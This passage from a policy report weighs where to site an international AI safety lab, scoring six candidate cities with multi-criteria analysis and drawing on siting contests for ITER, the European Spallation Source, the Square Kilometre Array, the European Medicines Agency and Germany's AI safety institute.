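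Singapore has concentrated on bringing researchers together. Its consensus document on safety research has contributors from leading companies in the United States and China, which is some evidence that the researchers the lab would want to hire would work together there. However, it gives little indication of whether their governments would let them do so permanently.

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. It would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI* (2026). The government is putting the compact ahead of a domestic AI law (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). Somebody would have to carry out the independent checks, which could give Britain a reason to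 offer London as a host for the lab.

Britain hosted both countries at its 2023 AI summit, where they signed a declaration on the technology's risks. But *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) notes that Britain also signed agreements with the United States on shared safety standards around that time, and China had no equivalent. Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, called AI safety one of the few openings for cooperation between Britain and China.

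Donald Trump may be harder to persuade than Xi. When they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two sides also still disagree about AI chips and export controls.

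A lab has better prospects than a compact because it makes no rules. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That exchange would be close to the lab's own work, but sharing testing methods is a much smaller step than letting foreigners test a model.

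### Would the United States stay?

The United States could leave the lab even if it likes the host country. On 7 January 2026, Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international bodies, 35 outside the UN and 31 within it, saying they were contrary to American interests. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists them all. The United States had already given notice that it would leave the World Health Organization in Geneva, and NE Global's *U.S. plans to exit dozens of international organizations* reports that it is also leaving UNESCO, in Paris, for the third time.

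The host city seems to have had little to do with which organisations the United States left. The 66 include the UN's trade and development body in Geneva, an environmental commission in Montreal, an anti-piracy agreement with its centre in Singapore, the renewable energy agency in Abu Dhabi and a cotton committee in Washington. Many work on climate, development or human rights. The IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency in Geneva that works on AI standards, are not on the list. This suggests that the United States stays in organisations where it sees a security or commercial benefit, so founders should present the lab as a source of better tests for American models.

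However, the list also includes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists assess evidence for governments much as the *International AI Safety Report* does. Trump's review of other organisations continues. If the United States paid a quarter of the example lab's €100 million staff budget and then left, the other members would have to find €25 million a year or cut 50 posts. The founders could limit the damage by asking for a multi-year commitment, as CERN does, and by keeping the American share small enough for the other members to cover.

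### A lab without China

Some would say that this diplomacy isn't worth the trouble. If China is never going to join, neutrality gains the lab nothing and makes recruiting harder, since London has far more safety researchers than Zurich. A lab funded by Britain, Canada, France and Japan could put its main campus in London and still hire Chinese citizens who already live abroad. American companies might also share more with it. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) says that middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate on AI, so there may be enough willing funders without the United States or China.

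The choice between Zurich and London depends partly on how much more likely China would be to join a lab in Zurich. Suppose, using invented numbers, that choosing Zurich would reduce the lab's research by 10%, and that Chinese membership would add 40% by giving the lab access to Chinese models and the people who know them. Zurich is then the better choice only if it raises the chance that China joins by more than 25 percentage points (10/40), for example from 20% to above 45%.

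Moving the lab from London to Zurich could make a large difference if the main obstacle is that Beijing doesn't trust a British host. It would barely help if the main obstacle is that Washington won't let China near American models, because Washington would object in Zurich too. China's record with ITER and the aviation agency makes Washington's objection seem the more likely obstacle, though neither body handles secrets of this kind. The founders should ask both governments privately about London and Zurich before paying for a neutral host that might not change either government's answer.

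A lab based in London could also open a site of 30 researchers in Zurich or Singapore for joint work with Chinese developers. This would cost about €1 million a year extra, and most of the lab's specialists could stay where they are. The arrangement would work only if China accepted a lab whose main campus was in a NATO country. If China refused, the founders would have to decide whether its membership was worth moving the main campus.

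## Scoring the six candidate cities

Each of the six cities has something the others lack. The Bay Area has the most safety researchers, Zurich is probably the easiest for rival powers to accept, and Singapore is the cheapest. Writing these judgements as numbers lets anyone who disagrees change one and see whether the result changes. The usual technique, multi-criteria decision analysis, rates every option on several measures, weights each rating by how much that measure matters, and adds up the results.

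### Conditions a city must meet first

Adding up ratings lets a strength make up for a weakness, and some weaknesses are too serious for that. Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British officials, suggests setting absolute minimums and removing any option that falls below one. It also warns against setting them too tightly. Four seem justified here:

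- The host can lawfully admit staff from every country that funds the lab.
- American companies can lawfully supply the lab with chips and unreleased models.
- The host can give the lab enough legal protection to publish unwelcome findings.
- No funder that the lab can't do without refuses the city.

If the funders include the United States, China and their usual partners, all six cities can meet the first three conditions, though some would need special arrangements. A London lab would have to stay outside the civil service to hire Chinese citizens. A Singapore lab would need an American licence for advanced chips, or would have to rent them from an American company. The Bay Area would fail if Iran were a funder. The founders can apply the fourth condition only after asking the American and Chinese governments.

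### Putting different measures on one scale

The measures come in different units, such as people, percentages and euros. The most common way to combine them, according to *Ratings and rankings* (2011), is to rescale each one from 0 to 1:

score = (value − worst) / (best − worst)

In the 2019 survey of AI researchers, for example, 58% of non-residents said they might move to the United States, 35% to Britain and 8% to Singapore. London's score for willingness to move is therefore (35 − 8) / (58 − 8) = 0.54. The same formula works for cost, with the highest cost as the worst value. Where no sensible number exists, the best city gets 1, the worst gets 0, and the others get scores in between, based on judgement.

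| Measure | London | Bay Area | Zurich | Paris | Montreal | Singapore | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Judgement |
| Safety pool | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | Measured: 0 to 265 specialists |
| Willingness to move | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.00 | Measured: 8% to 58%, by country |
| Cost | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 1.00 | Estimated: €47m to €27m a year |
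| Visas | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | Judgement |
| Legal status | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Judgement |
| Export burden | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | Judgement |
| Neutrality | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | Judgement |

A higher score is always better, so a 1 for export burden means the lightest burden. The visa scores are based on the assumption that the lab is an ordinary employer.

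The talent scores are judgements because the available city counts are old and cover different groups of people. Sequoia Capital, an American investment firm, estimates that London has about 20,000 engineers with some AI expertise, more than double any other European city. fDi Intelligence, a business publication, gives 7,624 for Paris and 5,800 for Zurich. Paris scores higher than its engineer count alone would justify because it has a large public research base. London isn't further behind the Bay Area because extra talent is less useful once a city can easily fill 100 posts.

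The zeros for safety specialists in Paris and Singapore are too low. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project at Georgetown University, counts 1,159 English-language AI safety articles with a French author from 2019 to 2024, compared with 1,486 for Canada and 2,471 for Britain. In a smaller set of heavily cited articles, Singapore has 165 and Canada has 209. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*, an online essay, gives Singapore an honourable mention and lists Montreal among cities with many technology workers but no safety hub. These sources count articles or describe communities, so they can't replace a count of specialists, but Singapore should score above 0.

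Business activity gives some support to Singapore's high score for neutrality. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind opened applied AI labs there within a year, while Chinese companies such as Tencent invested more. But companies can leave more easily than a treaty organisation can, and neither the US nor the Chinese government had to approve of the other's presence.

### Choosing the weights

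Under swing weighting, each criterion's weight depends on how much the gap between the worst and best options matters. People tend instead to give the highest weight to whatever sounds most important. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a British government guide, illustrates the mistake with a family buying a car. Safety matters to the family, but if all the cars on their list are about equally safe, it doesn't help them choose, so it should get a low weight.

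Founders give 100 points to the gap they care about most and score the others in proportion to how much they matter. For founders in a hurry, the top gap might be the one between no safety specialists and 265. They might then give 80 points each to the gaps in visas and willingness to move, 60 to the gap in talent, and 20 to each of the other four. The points add up to 400, so dividing each score by four gives the percentages in the first column below. All three sets of weights are invented, and each represents founders with a different priority.

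| Measure | Recruit quickly | Include China | Contain cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| Safety pool | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Willingness to move | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Cost | 5% | 5% | 40% |
| Visas | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Legal status | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| Export burden | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Neutrality | 5% | 30% | 5% |

Weights chosen this way apply only to the cities on the list. The cost gap is €20 million because the list includes Montreal and Singapore. If both dropped out, the gap would shrink to €3 million, but the formula would still give the cheapest remaining city a 1 and Zurich a 0. The founders would therefore need to cut the weight on cost to about a seventh of its old level relative to the other weights.

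### Three different winners

| City | Recruit quickly | Include China | Contain cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.61 (2nd) | 0.54 (2nd) | 0.45 (3rd) |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 0.63 (1st) | 0.36 (6th) | 0.38 (4th) |
| Zurich | 0.27 (5th) | 0.59 (1st) | 0.24 (6th) |
| Paris | 0.36 (4th) | 0.45 (3rd) | 0.33 (5th) |
| Montreal | 0.38 (3rd) | 0.43 (5th) | 0.60 (1st) |
| Singapore | 0.22 (6th) | 0.45 (4th) | 0.52 (2nd) |

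The Bay Area and Zurich each come first in one run and last in another. London wins none of the runs but always places in the top three. If all eight measures have equal weight, London comes first, with 0.56 to Montreal's 0.49.

If founders want China in the lab, the choice is mostly between Zurich and London, and it depends on the weight they give neutrality. On the other seven measures, with their weights kept in proportion, London scores 0.595 and Zurich 0.407, a lead of 0.188 for London. Zurich leads by 0.6 on neutrality. If w is the weight on neutrality, the cities tie when

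0.6 × w = 0.188 × (1 − w)

which gives w = 0.24. Zurich wins if neutrality has more than 24% of the total weight. That is a lot for one measure out of eight, and it makes sense only if a neutral host would really change China's decision.

The other two pairs of cities also switch order at particular weights. Montreal overtakes London once cost has more than 23% of the weight. London overtakes the Bay Area in the first run if visas get 22% instead of 20%, a difference too small for anyone to justify.

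### Pairs of cities

A second site can make up for some of the main campus's weaknesses. But adding two cities' scores would be wrong, because a 0 only means the worst of the six. The Government Analysis Function's guide says that choosing a combination of options requires a scale on which zero means no value. The alternative is to score each pair as a new option.

Suppose 170 of the example lab's technical staff work at the main campus and 30 at the second site. On every measure except cost, assume that the pair gets the main campus's score, plus half the difference if the second city scores higher. The pair's cost is each city's cost for the staff who work there, plus €1 million a year for running a second site.

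| Priority | Best single city | Best pair |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit quickly | Bay Area, 0.63 | Bay Area with a London site, 0.76 |
| Include China | Zurich, 0.59 | Zurich with a Bay Area site, 0.72 |
| Contain cost | Montreal, 0.60 | Montreal with a Bay Area site, 0.66 |

The Bay Area is in the best pair in every run, mainly because of its scores for talent, safety pool and willingness to move. Putting the main campus in London and the second site in the Bay Area scores 0.75 in the first run, almost the same as the reverse. London looks like the better main campus, since a sudden change in American immigration rules would then affect 30 people instead of 170.

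The assumption that a second site would close half of each gap is a guess, and a generous one for a site of 30 people. If it closed only a quarter, Montreal would do slightly better alone, because the extra cost would outweigh the benefit, but the Bay Area site would still be worthwhile for London and Zurich. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* gives another reason for two sites, which the scores leave out. It argues that safety researchers in Britain and the Bay Area already have different priorities, and that the resulting debate improves the work of both.

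### Faults in the method

The table counts some advantages twice. Safety specialists are also AI researchers, so the Bay Area gets credit for the same people under both talent and safety pool. With the talent row removed and the other weights scaled up, London wins the first run by 0.60 to 0.57.

The importance of visas depends on the lab's legal form. The Government Analysis Function's guide says to watch for cases like this, where people can't compare two measures because "it depends" on a third. London does well here partly because the table assumes the lab is an ordinary employer. If it were a treaty organisation and every host granted its staff entry rights, visas would no longer distinguish the cities. Without the visa row, the Bay Area leads London by 0.79 to 0.52 in the first run, and Zurich's lead in the second grows from 0.05 to 0.13. Founders should therefore choose the lab's legal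 form before they score anything.

The scores also look more exact than they are. The OECD's Better Life Index lets users choose how much each part of life counts, and *Rank-optimal weighting* (Lorenz, Brauer and Lorenz, 2016) found that 19 of its 36 countries could come first under suitable weights. The ranking of the six cities is even more sensitive to the weights, because any of them can come first, even if each measure must have at least 5% of the weight. Paris, which wins none of the three runs, comes first if legal status gets 40%, visas get 30% and everything else gets 5%. Changing a single judgement can also change the result. If London's neutrality score rose from 0.4 to 0.6, it would beat Zurich in the second run.

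It therefore helps to check whether a result holds under other methods. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) recalculates its country rankings with seven ways of scaling the data and three sets of weights for each, and then with methods that use only the order of the countries. One of these, the Copeland rule, compares options in pairs. London passes a simple version of this test because it beats each of the other five cities on more measures than it loses. This version ignores the size of the gaps and treats all eight measures as equally important, but it doesn't depend on the exact scores.

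Averages can also hide a fatal weakness. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one country that scores 0.5 on two measures and another that scores 1 and 0. Their averages are equal, although the second country may have a disastrous problem. The Bay Area is like the second country, since it leads the first run despite three zeros.

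One remedy is the geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them and so penalises very low ones. It can't be applied to the raw scores, because a single 0 makes the whole result 0. That would eliminate every city except London and Montreal for being the worst of six at something, even if it was still acceptable. If the scores are first rescaled to run from 0.1 to 1, London beats the Bay Area by 0.62 to 0.45 in the first run and Zurich by 0.55 to 0.45 in the second. Montreal still wins the third. The 0.1 is arbitrary, and a higher floor would penalise weaknesses less, so the pass-or-fail conditions are a better way for founders to catch fatal weaknesses.

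The Government Analysis Function's guide recommends leaving cost out of the scores and comparing it with the benefits afterwards. With the recruit-quickly weights and no cost row, London scores 0.64 for €44 million a year and Montreal 0.35 for €30 million. Paris and Zurich drop out because London scores higher than either and costs no more. The founders then have to decide whether London's advantage over Montreal is worth an extra €14 million a year, which is a clearer question than what percentage weight to give cost. The scores don't show that London is nearly twice as good, because only the differences between them are meaningful.

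British policy allows this kind of scoring only for shortening a long list of options, and requires a cost-benefit analysis for the final choice. Founders would be wise to do the same, using the scores to pick two or three cities to examine closely.

### The verdict on each city

London is the safest choice for founders who haven't settled their priorities, since it has a large pool of specialists, good visa options, and no disastrous score. Its main drawback is that the lab would compete with the AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind for those specialists. Nvidia is also putting $250 million into British AI safety research, which should add to the competition. Koopman (2026) reports in *Nvidia’s $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'* that the investment could also deepen Britain's dependence on American technology.

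The San Francisco Bay Area has far more of the people the lab would need than any other city. But American immigration policy is too unstable for a main campus that has to bring in 100 foreigners, and China is unlikely to accept a lab there. The Bay Area makes more sense as a second site.

Zurich is the best choice if China's membership depends on which country hosts the lab, and it also scores highest on legal status. But it has almost no safety specialists and costs as much as London. The Swiss government would also need some persuading. When Swissinfo asked about a European "CERN for AI", the communications ministry said it was open to cooperation but had no concrete talks about joining or hosting one.

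Partners can work freely in Paris, which makes it good for families, and France has a workable legal status for international bodies. But London matches or beats Paris on everything in the table except legal status, so Paris would need to offer something extra, such as a building or a large share of the budget.

Montreal offers the best value, with low costs, light export controls and a strong academic community around Mila. Few experienced safety specialists live there, and foreigners who want to stay permanently will usually need French. A lab there would probably need a Bay Area site to find enough senior staff.

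Singapore is cheap, quick to issue work passes and on good terms with both powers. However, it attracted the least interest of the six cities in the 2019 survey, and American chip rules could delay the lab's opening.

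## Running the contest between governments that want the lab

Scores can narrow the list to two or three cities, but a government in each still has to offer a building, money and legal privileges. Founders of joint facilities usually choose the site through a contest. They publish what they need and call for bids, experts check the bids, and ministers decide. The winner often gives the losers something so that they stay in the project and keep paying for it.

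Experts rarely make the final decision. They can rule out a bad site, but several bids usually pass, and the technical differences between those bids matter less to ministers than jobs at home and promises to allies. Hosts also tend to pay much more than other members, so the country most willing to pay has a big advantage. The best technical bid can therefore lose even if everyone has read the experts' report.

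### Fusion, neutrons and radio astronomy

ITER, the fusion project, had four candidate sites: Cadarache in France, Vandellòs in Spain, Rokkasho in Japan and Clarington in Canada. Experts found in early 2003 that all four met the requirements. The EU could put forward only one, so in November 2003 it chose Cadarache and gave Spain the headquarters of the European agency that supplies ITER's parts. Canada soon dropped out.

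The six remaining members then split evenly. China and Russia supported the EU's site, while the United States and South Korea supported Japan's. Many people thought the United States did so because France had opposed the Iraq war, an issue unrelated to fusion. The members needed a consensus, so the deadlock lasted about 18 months, until 28 June 2005.

A deal on compensation ended the contest. In the spring of 2005 the EU and Japan agreed on what the host would pay and what the loser would get, before they had agreed which of them would host. Japan then gave up its bid for Rokkasho. The EU took on about half the construction cost, which was then estimated at roughly €5 billion. Japan paid about a tenth, but it got a fifth of the staff posts, about a fifth of the industrial orders and European support for a Japanese director-general. The EU also promised about €340 million for joint fusion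 research in Japan, some of it at Rokkasho, and Japan matched that sum.

Agreeing on the consolation prize before choosing the site is a good idea, because neither side then has a reason to make it too small or too large. But founders shouldn't copy the prize of reserving a fifth of the posts for one nationality, which would make it much harder for the lab to hire senior staff from such a small field.

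The European Spallation Source, which makes beams of neutrons for studying materials, had three bidders: Lund in Sweden, Bilbao in Spain and Debrecen in Hungary. A European review in 2008 found all three sites workable and didn't pick a winner. Sweden had spent the previous years gathering support. It offered to pay a large share of the cost and brought in Denmark as a partner, with the data centre planned for Copenhagen. At a meeting in Brussels on 28 May 2009, most of the countries present backed Lund. Within weeks Spain accepted a deal under which Bilbao would build components. Sweden and Denmark eventually covered 47.5% of a construction budget of €1.84 billion, in 2013 prices.

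South Africa and Australia competed for the Square Kilometre Array, a giant radio telescope. This is the only one of the three contests in which experts named a favourite. Early in 2012 their committee narrowly preferred South Africa. On 25 May 2012 the project's members that weren't bidding decided to split the telescope. South Africa got most of the dishes, and Australia got fewer dishes but all the low-frequency antennas. Britain later kept the headquarters. Construction began in 2021 and was expected to cost about €1.3 billion.

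Splitting the telescope project between two countries was defensible because the low-frequency antennas and the dishes don't have to stand together, and both countries had already built smaller telescopes that the project could use. Splitting a lab to avoid an argument would do more harm, because its researchers work less well when they are on different continents.

### The European Medicines Agency

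The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, had to leave London because of Brexit. Its move is the most useful precedent for the lab because the agency's main asset was its staff of about 900, who could refuse to move.

Nineteen cities bid in the summer of 2017 to host the European Medicines Agency. The governments had agreed on six criteria, including transport links, schools, jobs for partners and a building that would be ready on time. They did not weight the criteria, and the European Commission assessed the bids without ranking them, so a minister could use the criteria to defend almost any choice. Some bidders also offered incentives. Ireland offered €78 million over ten years, Vienna promised a nursery and Milan offered access to a gym, according to Medical Xpress (2017).

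That September, after staff had been able to study the bids, the agency asked them how likely they were to stay with it in each city, and 92% answered, according to BioPharm International's *EMA Provides Update on Relocation Preparedness and Impact on Staff Retention*. At least 65% of staff said they were likely to move to each of the five most popular cities, but fewer than 30% said so for each of the bottom eight, according to RAPS's *EMA Warns of Major Staff Losses in HQ Relocation*. The agency published these results before the vote. It warned in its *Update on EMA relocation preparedness* that it could no longer function with such heavy staff losses.

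Ministers from the 27 remaining member states voted in secret on 20 November 2017. The first-round totals come from Pharma Manufacturing's *Amsterdam Beats Out Milan in EMA HQ Tie-Breaker* (2017), and the totals for the other two rounds come from Nordic Life Science's *Amsterdam selected as new location for EMA*.

| Round | Milan | Amsterdam | Copenhagen | How it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 20 | 20 | 3, 2 and 1 points for each country's top three |
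| Second | 12 | 9 | 5 | One vote each, 14 needed to win |
| Third | 13 | 13 | Out | One vote each, lots if tied |

The vote on where to put the EU drug agency ended in a tie between Amsterdam and Milan because one of the 27 voters abstained. Baczynska's *Amsterdam to host EU drug agency in lucky-dip thriller* reports that Italy's EU affairs minister said it was Slovakia, whose own city had come fourth. The Estonian minister chairing the meeting then drew lots, and Milan lost, although it had never been behind in the voting. Agence Europe's *Amsterdam inherits European Medicines Agency and Paris gets European Banking Authority* reports that the contest for the European Banking Authority on the same day also ended in a draw.

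Italy and the city of Milan challenged the decision in court, but in July 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it couldn't review it, because the governments had made a political choice among themselves. The EU has since improved its procedure. When it chose a seat for its anti-money-laundering authority in February 2024, the bidders appeared at public hearings, and the European Parliament and the member states voted together, choosing Frankfurt in the first round.

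The staff survey may have influenced the ministers. Hogan Lovells' *EMA relocation* lists Amsterdam, Milan and Copenhagen among the five most popular cities, and those were the three finalists. But popular cities are often in rich, well-connected countries, so these three might have done well without the survey.

### How many people moved to Amsterdam

Amsterdam came top of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) staff survey, with 81% willing to move there, according to NovaMedica (2018). By August 2018 the agency was more pessimistic about how many would move and was already cutting back its work. DutchNews' *Three in 10 EMA staff won't move to Amsterdam* (2018) gives possible reasons for staff not moving, including pay cuts of up to 24%, a housing shortage and the lack of an EU-funded international school. Dutch law also restricts successive temporary contracts.

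The worst fears didn't come true. *EMA Loses More Than 100 Staffers in Move to Amsterdam, Board Says* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the agency had 897 staff before the move, a low of 730 in October 2019 and 775 that December. These headcounts understate the departures because they include new recruits. The European Medicines Agency says it lost 159 people in 2019, or about 18% of the original staff. The survey had implied 19%, a remarkably good forecast for a question about a hypothetical move. The match is partly luck, because some people had left before 2019 and the 159 include short-term staff whom the agency couldn't transfer.

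Even this fairly successful move was slow and disruptive. In June 2019, three months after the agency opened in Amsterdam, 312 of its 776 staff were still teleworking from London, according to Agence Europe's *European Medicines Agency is having difficulty continuing its activities*. Relocation and other Brexit work cost the agency €15.5 million in 2018 and €59.6 million in 2019, according to Brennan's *Brexit Costs EMA Almost €60M in 2019* (2019).

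The old London office has been a longer-lasting problem because its lease runs until 2039 and has no early exit. At the end of 2019 the agency still owed an estimated €417 million in rent and charges, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Report on the annual accounts of the European Medicines Agency (EMA)*. This was more than its entire 2020 budget. The agency had argued in the High Court that Brexit should end the lease, but it lost, according to Real Asset Insight's *€450m Brexit bill for the EU as London office stands empty*.

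The European Medicines Agency sublet its London offices to WeWork, an office company that went bankrupt and suspended its rent payments (The Irish Times, *EU faces potential €450mn post-Brexit bill on empty London offices*, 2024). The EU has had to cover part of the rent. *Brexit keeps costing (a lot)* (Bonini, 2026) puts the extra payments at €37.5 million for 2024 to 2026, with another €12.3 million planned for 2027.

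### Germany's AI safety institute

The closest recent case is a contest within one country, Germany. Its National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an AI Safety and Security Institute. Proposed budgets ranged from €60 million to at least €75 million a year (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*), so the institute could be roughly the size of the international lab.

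Cities and states started campaigning at once to host Germany's AI security institute. According to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026), Munich pointed to its technology companies and research community, Darmstadt to its engineers and cybersecurity experts, and Saarbrücken to its computer scientists. Dresden had supporters in parliament, and Bonn had the headquarters of the federal cybersecurity agency.

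Saarbrücken, the capital of the small state of Saarland, made a serious bid. The city has a university with a strong computer science department, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, the CISPA cybersecurity centre and two Max Planck Institutes. The state's leader, Anke Rehlinger, offered financial help, which could include temporarily paying the institute's rent.

On 31 August the federal government announced that it had chosen Berlin for the institute. The choice applies only to the first phase, when expertise will come from the cybersecurity agency and the Federal Network Agency, which regulates networks such as telecoms and energy. Pralle and colleagues cite reports that the government wanted the institute close to its ministries. The chancellery and two ministries took part in the decision. The government doesn't seem to have issued a public call for bids with criteria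 that the cities could respond to.

Saarland's economy minister complained about the process, saying he would have preferred one decision for the whole institute, made strictly on its merits. He said the state would try again in the second phase, for which the government hasn't chosen a location.

His complaint has some merit. By the second phase, the institute will probably have staff with homes and children at school in Berlin, and the EMA's experience shows how hard it is to move such people. A first phase that ministers call provisional can easily decide the permanent location. The founders of an international lab should therefore hold one contest for the permanent site, even if the lab starts in borrowed offices.

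Berlin may well have been the right choice for Germany. Pralle and colleagues argue that the institute's main job will be to advise the federal government, sometimes at short notice and with classified material. They also think recruiting may be easier in a capital. The recruiting argument applies to the lab too, but the advising argument doesn't, because the lab would answer to several governments and can't be close to all of them.

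### Before the bids arrive

Before anyone bids, founders should ask every government whose money or models the lab needs to name the cities it would refuse. If governments can still refuse cities after the bids are in, they can also use a refusal to help a friendly government's bid.

The organisers should publish the criteria and their weights before governments bid, because anyone who sets the weights afterwards can see which city those weights favour. Percentage weights are hard to set in advance, since the right ones depend on how much the bids differ on each criterion. It would be better to publish exchange rates, such as how many million euros it is worth to hire staff one month sooner. Bidders could then work out whether to spend their money on a grander building or on quicker visas.

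The lab has no staff to survey, but it can survey the people it hopes to hire. The EMA's method is worth copying closely. It waited until the bids were public, named the cities, and asked each person about every one. The lab should also state the salary and report the answers of senior specialists separately. With 100 replies, a gap of less than about 13 percentage points between two cities could easily be due to chance. The EMA's gaps were far larger. Researchers who don't work for the lab will answer less often and less carefully than the EMA's employees did, so founders should treat only big differences as real.

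### Who scores and who votes

An expert panel should first decide which bids meet the minimum conditions, then score those that do and publish the scores. Its members shouldn't come from bidding countries or take instructions from ministers. Ministers would then choose among the bids that passed. They could pick the second-best one, for instance to keep an important funder, but they would have to say so publicly.

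It is better to let the governments make the final choice, although some people would prefer the cleaner process of letting the experts decide outright. The governments have to pay for the lab for decades, and a finance minister who had no say in the location will be quicker to cut the money. The panel's scores will also depend on guesses about visas and politics, on which it has no special authority. Publishing the scores gets much of the benefit of letting the experts decide, because it makes a bad choice embarrassing for the governments.

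The voting rule has to work even when governments behave badly. ITER's need for consensus let a quarrel about another subject delay the project, and the EMA's rule let one abstention leave the final to be decided by drawing lots. For the lab, each government could rank the shortlisted cities on a single ballot. The city with the fewest first choices is eliminated, and each government that ranked it first has its vote moved to its next choice. This repeats until one city has a majority. If two cities tie, the one with the higher expert score wins. Governments couldn't bargain between rounds because they would vote only once, and an abstention would at worst cause a tie that the expert scores would settle.

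The Square Kilometre Array did not let bidders vote on their own sites. With two finalists, this rule matters less than it seems to, because their votes for themselves would cancel out. A bidder gains more from having several close allies, as Sweden did, and no voting rule can do much about that.

### What a free building is worth

Ministers notice host subsidies more than any other part of a bid, and subsidies are easy to overrate. Suppose the example lab, with 200 technical staff at €500,000 a year each, has two bids. City A offers no subsidy, but the lab could fill its posts there steadily over two years. City B offers a free building for ten years, saving the lab €3 million a year in rent, but filling the same posts would take three years. All these figures are invented, though the rent is plausible for an expensive city.

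When a lab fills 200 posts at a steady pace, on average half of them are empty while it hires. City A therefore loses 200 × 2 / 2 = 200 researcher-years over two years of hiring, and City B loses 200 × 3 / 2 = 300 over three years. The free building saves €30 million, enough to pay for 60 more researcher-years.

| Over the first ten years | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years with every post filled | 2,000 | 2,000 |
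| Lost while hiring | 200 | 300 |
| Bought with the rent saved | 0 | 60 |
| Total | 1,800 | 1,760 |

City A wins despite offering nothing. Each extra year of hiring loses the lab 100 researcher-years, so ten years of free rent would make up for a delay of only 0.6 years, or about seven months. A temporary offer like Saarland's is worth much less. Two years of free rent would make up for a delay of about six weeks.

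This result depends on whether the lab can keep unspent money. City B's slower hiring leaves €50 million unspent, and the table assumes that the funders take it back at the end of each year, as governments often do. If the lab could keep it and hire more people later, City B would gain another 100 researcher-years and win by 1,860 to 1,800. Founders should want a rule that allows this anyway. Pralle and colleagues describe one in Germany, where SPRIND, the federal innovation agency, can carry over part of its annual allocation.

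But City B's lead would then be only 60 researcher-years out of 1,860, and it would disappear if the staff there were about 3% less productive. Lower productivity is quite likely in a city where hiring is slow, because slow hiring usually means that the people the lab most wants have turned it down. The lab could also take longer to find the senior staff who train everyone else. And some research is worth less when it comes late, such as a test for a model that its developer has since replaced.

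Rent is only about 3% of the lab's staff budget, so a free building can't make up for noticeably worse recruitment. The €78 million Ireland offered for the EMA was also only about 2% of the agency's annual budget. But a host that paid €20 million a year for ten years would fund 400 researcher-years, as many as the lab would lose through a four-year hiring delay. An offer of that size is worth taking seriously, as long as the host commits the money in a treaty or a binding contract.

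The lab should also put a monetary value on subsidies in kind. The European Medicines Agency's *Annual accounts financial year 2025* says the Dutch government gave the agency furniture and equipment, along with a cash incentive, as part of the lease. The lab should value such gifts at what it would otherwise have spent on them, which is zero for anything it would never have bought, such as a marble lobby.

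### Terms for losing, moving and closing

The founders should agree on the runner-up's compensation before the vote, as the EU and Japan did. The cheapest good option is probably the right to nominate the first director, provided the other members can reject a weak candidate. The lab needs a director anyway. A second site costs more, but it would suit a runner-up such as the Bay Area or Zurich, where the lab might want 30 people anyway. Other bidders could get visiting posts. The founding agreement should limit the number of sites, so the founders should not offer one to every losing bidder.

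Finally, the founders need to settle how the lab could leave its host country. They can't foresee what would make them want to move it, just as the EMA's managers didn't foresee Brexit when they signed a lease to 2039. But they can list some plausible causes, such as the host withdrawing from the lab or refusing entry to another member's scientists, and let the members move the lab by a two-thirds majority if one occurs.

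The EMA spent about €75 million on its move over two years, or roughly €84,000 for each person on staff beforehand. At that rate per person, moving the lab would cost about €17 million, and if it lost the same share of staff as the EMA, it would lose 36 of its 200 researchers. The host could guarantee the €17 million in advance and pay it if the move were the host's fault. A host confident of keeping its promises gives up little by agreeing to this. The lab should also insist on the right to end its lease every five years, whoever owns the building and even if the rent is higher. Without that right, a lab paying €3 million a year on a 20-year lease would still owe €45 million if it had to leave after five years.
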